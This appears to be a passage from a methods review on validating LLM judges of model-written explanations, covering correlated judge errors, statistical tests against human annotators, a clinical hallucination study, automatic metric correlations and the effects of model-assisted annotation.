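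*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language-model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. A judge that wrongly places Mull in Wales would likewise accept "Mull is a Welsh island" in an explanation it is rating.

Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating such errors from a small set of trusted examples. Researchers could build a set like this for explanations by inserting mistakes, for instance changing 40 passengers to 60, and then count how many the judge detects. Inserted mistakes are probably easier to detect than natural ones, so the set should also include real mistakes that specialists have confirmed.

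### Fair comparisons and formal tests

A judge can appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other simply because researchers compare it with an average. Suppose any two people's scores correlate at *r*, and the judge is exactly as good as a person. If all their errors are independent and equally large, the judge's correlation with the mean score of *k* people is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/k}}.$$

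If each pair of raters correlates at *r* = 0.5, one rater's scores correlate at about 0.61 with the average of three others. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives averaging as the likely reason its judge agreed with people better than people agreed with each other.

Comparing a judge with the whole range of human agreement is also a lenient test. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge's kappa for one quality was 0.82, and the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The judge passed because it matched the pair that agreed least, even though its kappa was measured against the experts' combined labels.

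Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a fairer procedure that leaves out each annotator in turn and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the remaining people. The judge beats an annotator if its success rate is significantly higher than the annotator's after a small allowance for the judge's lower cost, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

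That test requires the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. If $R_h$ is alpha for the human ratings and $R_m$ is alpha for the mixed ones, the judge passes when the data show with 95% confidence that

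$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h.$$

If human alpha is 0.60, for example, the mixed ratings have to stay above 0.56. Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs with one standard prompt, and in 95 with each judge's best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. All the judges passed on one dataset of reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness where human alpha was 0.90.

One image dataset had independent correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test against accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The researchers acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the model limits any test based on human annotations. They also advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because in simulations even random answers began to pass once alpha fell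 below 0.1.

### A clinical study of claims in explanations

The 2026 clinical study asked whether several copies of a model working together hallucinate less than one copy alone. Four models each worked alone and in three kinds of team, on 200 items from each of three tasks. The judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, split every explanation into atomic claims and applied three measures:

| Measure | What the judge compared | Possible labels |
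|---|---|---|
| Factuality, on medical exam questions | Each claim with the case, the answer options and a human-written gold explanation | Supported, contradicted, unverifiable |
| Faithfulness to the source, on two tasks using hospital records | Each claim with the record | Supported, contradicted, not in context |
| Logical consistency, on the same two tasks | Each pair of claims in an explanation, with the record available to settle apparent conflicts | Contradiction, compatible, unclear |

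If the exam material did not settle a claim, the judge searched 346,691 medical passages for evidence. Claims that neither reference could settle counted as "fabrications". The fabrication rate therefore includes true claims that the references don't cover, and the paper calls it an upper bound. For faithfulness, the reported rate includes only contradicted details, so a model could add a symptom that the record never mentions without raising its rate.

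To validate the judge, two of the authors independently labelled 150 exam claims, 100 claims about records and 100 pairs of claims, without seeing the judge's labels or which model had written the text. The judge's figures are averages of its agreement with each of them:

| Measure | Human-human agreement | Human-human kappa | Judge-human kappa | Human-human AC1 | Judge-human AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
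| Factuality | 64% | 0.407 | 0.552 | 0.486 | 0.615 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 64% | 0.435 | 0.494 | 0.483 | 0.500 |
| Logical consistency | 72% | 0.406 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.453 |

The judge agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in five of the six comparisons. Averaging people's labels can't explain this, because the researchers compared the judge with one annotator at a time. The judge may have been more accurate than either person, or one annotator may have been strict and the other lenient, with the judge in between. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. The annotators' agreement was also easy to exceed, since they disagreed on more than a third of the claims.

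The samples are also small. By the usual large-sample formula, the 95% margin of error on the human-human kappa is about 0.13 for factuality and 0.19 for logical consistency. The margins are probably wider for the two measures based on records, because several claims or pairs came from the same document. The data therefore support little more than the description "comparable".

Annotators also followed some of the judge's conventions. Their guidelines required them to treat different words for the same thing as equivalent "because the judge was told it does", and included a warning about a likely way to "disagree for the wrong reason". Without shared definitions, disagreement might reflect only different rules, but sharing them means that agreement can't show whether the rules are good. For example, annotators had to mark statements such as "The record does not give the captain's name" as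 supported if the name was absent, although no sentence in the record says so.

Even for "factuality", the annotators judged only whether the exam material supported a claim, not whether the claim was true, and the guidelines prohibited them from filling gaps with their own knowledge. The validation also excluded the search of medical passages. In a pilot, that search settled 68% of 336 claims that the gold explanations had left open. Many of the final factuality labels therefore depend on a step that nobody compared with human judgement.

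The judge's labels suggest that teamwork doesn't reliably reduce hallucination. Of 36 comparisons between a team and a single copy, 12 showed a clear difference. Hallucination fell in four of these, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models. Differences between models were much larger. On exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini working alone hallucinated an average of 15.3% of the claims in an explanation, compared with 29.7% for Llama 3.2 3B.

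A gap that large could remain despite a fair amount of judging error, but the smallest differences are less certain. In one task, the share of GPT-5.4-mini's claims involved in a logical contradiction fell from 0.7% to 0.1%. A judge that wrongly flagged slightly more contradictions in one style of writing could produce the same change. The paper also urges caution about this measure, on which the judge agreed least with the annotators.

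### How well automatic scores tracked crowd ratings

Yang and colleagues trained 13 models, all versions of T5-Large or OLMo-7B, to give a label and an explanation. They then compared automatic scores with ratings from crowd workers, who rated 120 explanations from each model.

The researchers tested four metrics. The Acceptability score comes from a model that Wiegreffe and colleagues had trained on human judgements to predict whether people would accept an explanation. Auto-J, TigerScore and Themis are language models trained to write a critique and give a score. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the workers' average answer to whether the explanation justified the label:

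| Metric | All three datasets | SICK (inference) | VitaminC (fact-checking) | XSUM Hallucination (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 0.484 | 0.466 | 0.469 | 0.475 |
| Themis | 0.387 | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.326 |
| TigerScore | −0.219 | −0.220 | −0.263 | −0.216 |
| Auto-J | 0.123 | −0.011 | 0.163 | 0.223 |

The paper describes lower TigerScores as better, so that metric's negative correlations are in the expected direction. Acceptability did best on every dataset, but a correlation of 0.484 is too low to rely on it for judging individual explanations.

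Some of the shortfall comes from inconsistency in the human scores. In one item, the premise is that a man performs a large jump, and the hypothesis is that a person in a blue jacket jumps onto a tall cement wall. The official label is "contradiction". Three models wrote the same explanation, that the relevant information was missing. Workers' average scores for it were 0.889, 0.778 and 0.222, while Acceptability gave it 0.036 each time. The low scores are more defensible, because missing information is a reason for "neutral" rather than "contradiction". No metric could correlate perfectly with ratings that vary this much for the same text.

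Averaging over many explanations should reduce this noise. Ranking the 13 models by their published averages gives a correlation with the human ranking of about 0.59 for Acceptability and 0.35 for Themis. But people's averages for 12 of the models lay between 0.589 and 0.679, so the human ranking is itself uncertain. Acceptability is useful for spotting large differences; for example, it and the workers ranked the same weak model last.

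The correlations also don't show whether a metric detects hallucinated details, since Yang and colleagues compared the metrics only with workers' answers about justification. Workers gave a full "yes" to the justification question about 59% of the time. The shortcoming they ticked most often was being too trivial, followed by insufficient justification and then hallucinated content.

### When the judge also writes the explanations

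Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025), in *Rule2Text*, had models explain logical rules that software had extracted from large databases of facts. One rule, put simply, is that luxury resorts are in the high-end price range. Three trained annotators, who didn't know which model had written each explanation, rated correctness and clarity from 1 to 5:

| Model | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.28 | 4.26 |
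| GPT-4o mini | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.67 | 4.70 |

In an earlier round, they also counted hallucinations. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo what type of thing each variable stood for raised correctness from 3.94 to 4.21, but hallucinated relations also rose slightly, from 0.09 to 0.13 per explanation. A judge that scored only correctness would have missed the increase in hallucinated relations.

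Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the explanations' correctness. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the annotators' averages and an alpha of 0.59. Scoring everything one point too high would lower alpha but not rank correlation, so the judge was probably better at ordering explanations than at assigning the right score. The paper gives no matching figures for agreement between the annotators, so readers can't tell whether the judge did as well as a person would.

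Gemini, the judge, was also the highest-rated writer. In a preliminary check, GPT-4o mini favoured its own explanations and Gemini did not. This eases the concern about favouritism, but a model that misreads a rule when explaining it may misread it again when grading the explanation. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li used highly scored explanations to train a smaller model, which could learn any errors the judge missed. They reserved the 100 human-checked examples for validation and testing, where such errors would be more likely to show up.

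### Annotators who have a model's help

People who check a model's ratings sometimes use a model themselves. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and o3 to mark errors in model-written solutions to maths, science and coding problems. People then rated the marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy (whether the marked spans contained errors) and completeness (whether the marks covered the major errors). They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to help verify their judgements and rate more consistently, but made the final decisions themselves. The average scores were 4.63 for maths and science and 4.55 for code.

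Help of this kind can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. Suppose two annotators and a model each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If each annotator then adopts the model's answer on a random half of the questions, the results are:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between annotators | 68% | 76% |
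| Agreement with the model | 68% | 84% |

Both kinds of agreement rise because the annotators now make some of the same mistakes as the model. In the 2026 study, the completeness score is the most vulnerable to this. If GPT-5, o3 and Gemini all miss an error, a rater who relies on Gemini will probably miss it too and give the marks full credit. Using an assistant from a different company reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, given the correlations Hossain and colleagues found.

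In two studies with a control group, seeing a model's suggestions moved people's labels towards the model's. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' labels for transcripts matched the model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, suggestions also made people more confident but no faster. Evaluating the model against the assisted labels raised its F1 score for some labels by as much as 0.56.

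These shifts don't prove that the help made the labels worse, since a person who accepts a good suggestion also moves closer to the model. A control group that rated the same solutions unaided would show how far Gemini's help had moved the scores. To test whether the help made ratings more accurate, researchers would also need solutions with known errors, including some that the assistant misses. If assisted raters caught more of the errors the assistant had pointed out than unaided raters did, but fewer of those it had missed, they would be relying on it too much. A simpler precaution is to have every annotator record an answer before seeing the model's, which preserves an independent judgement for each item.
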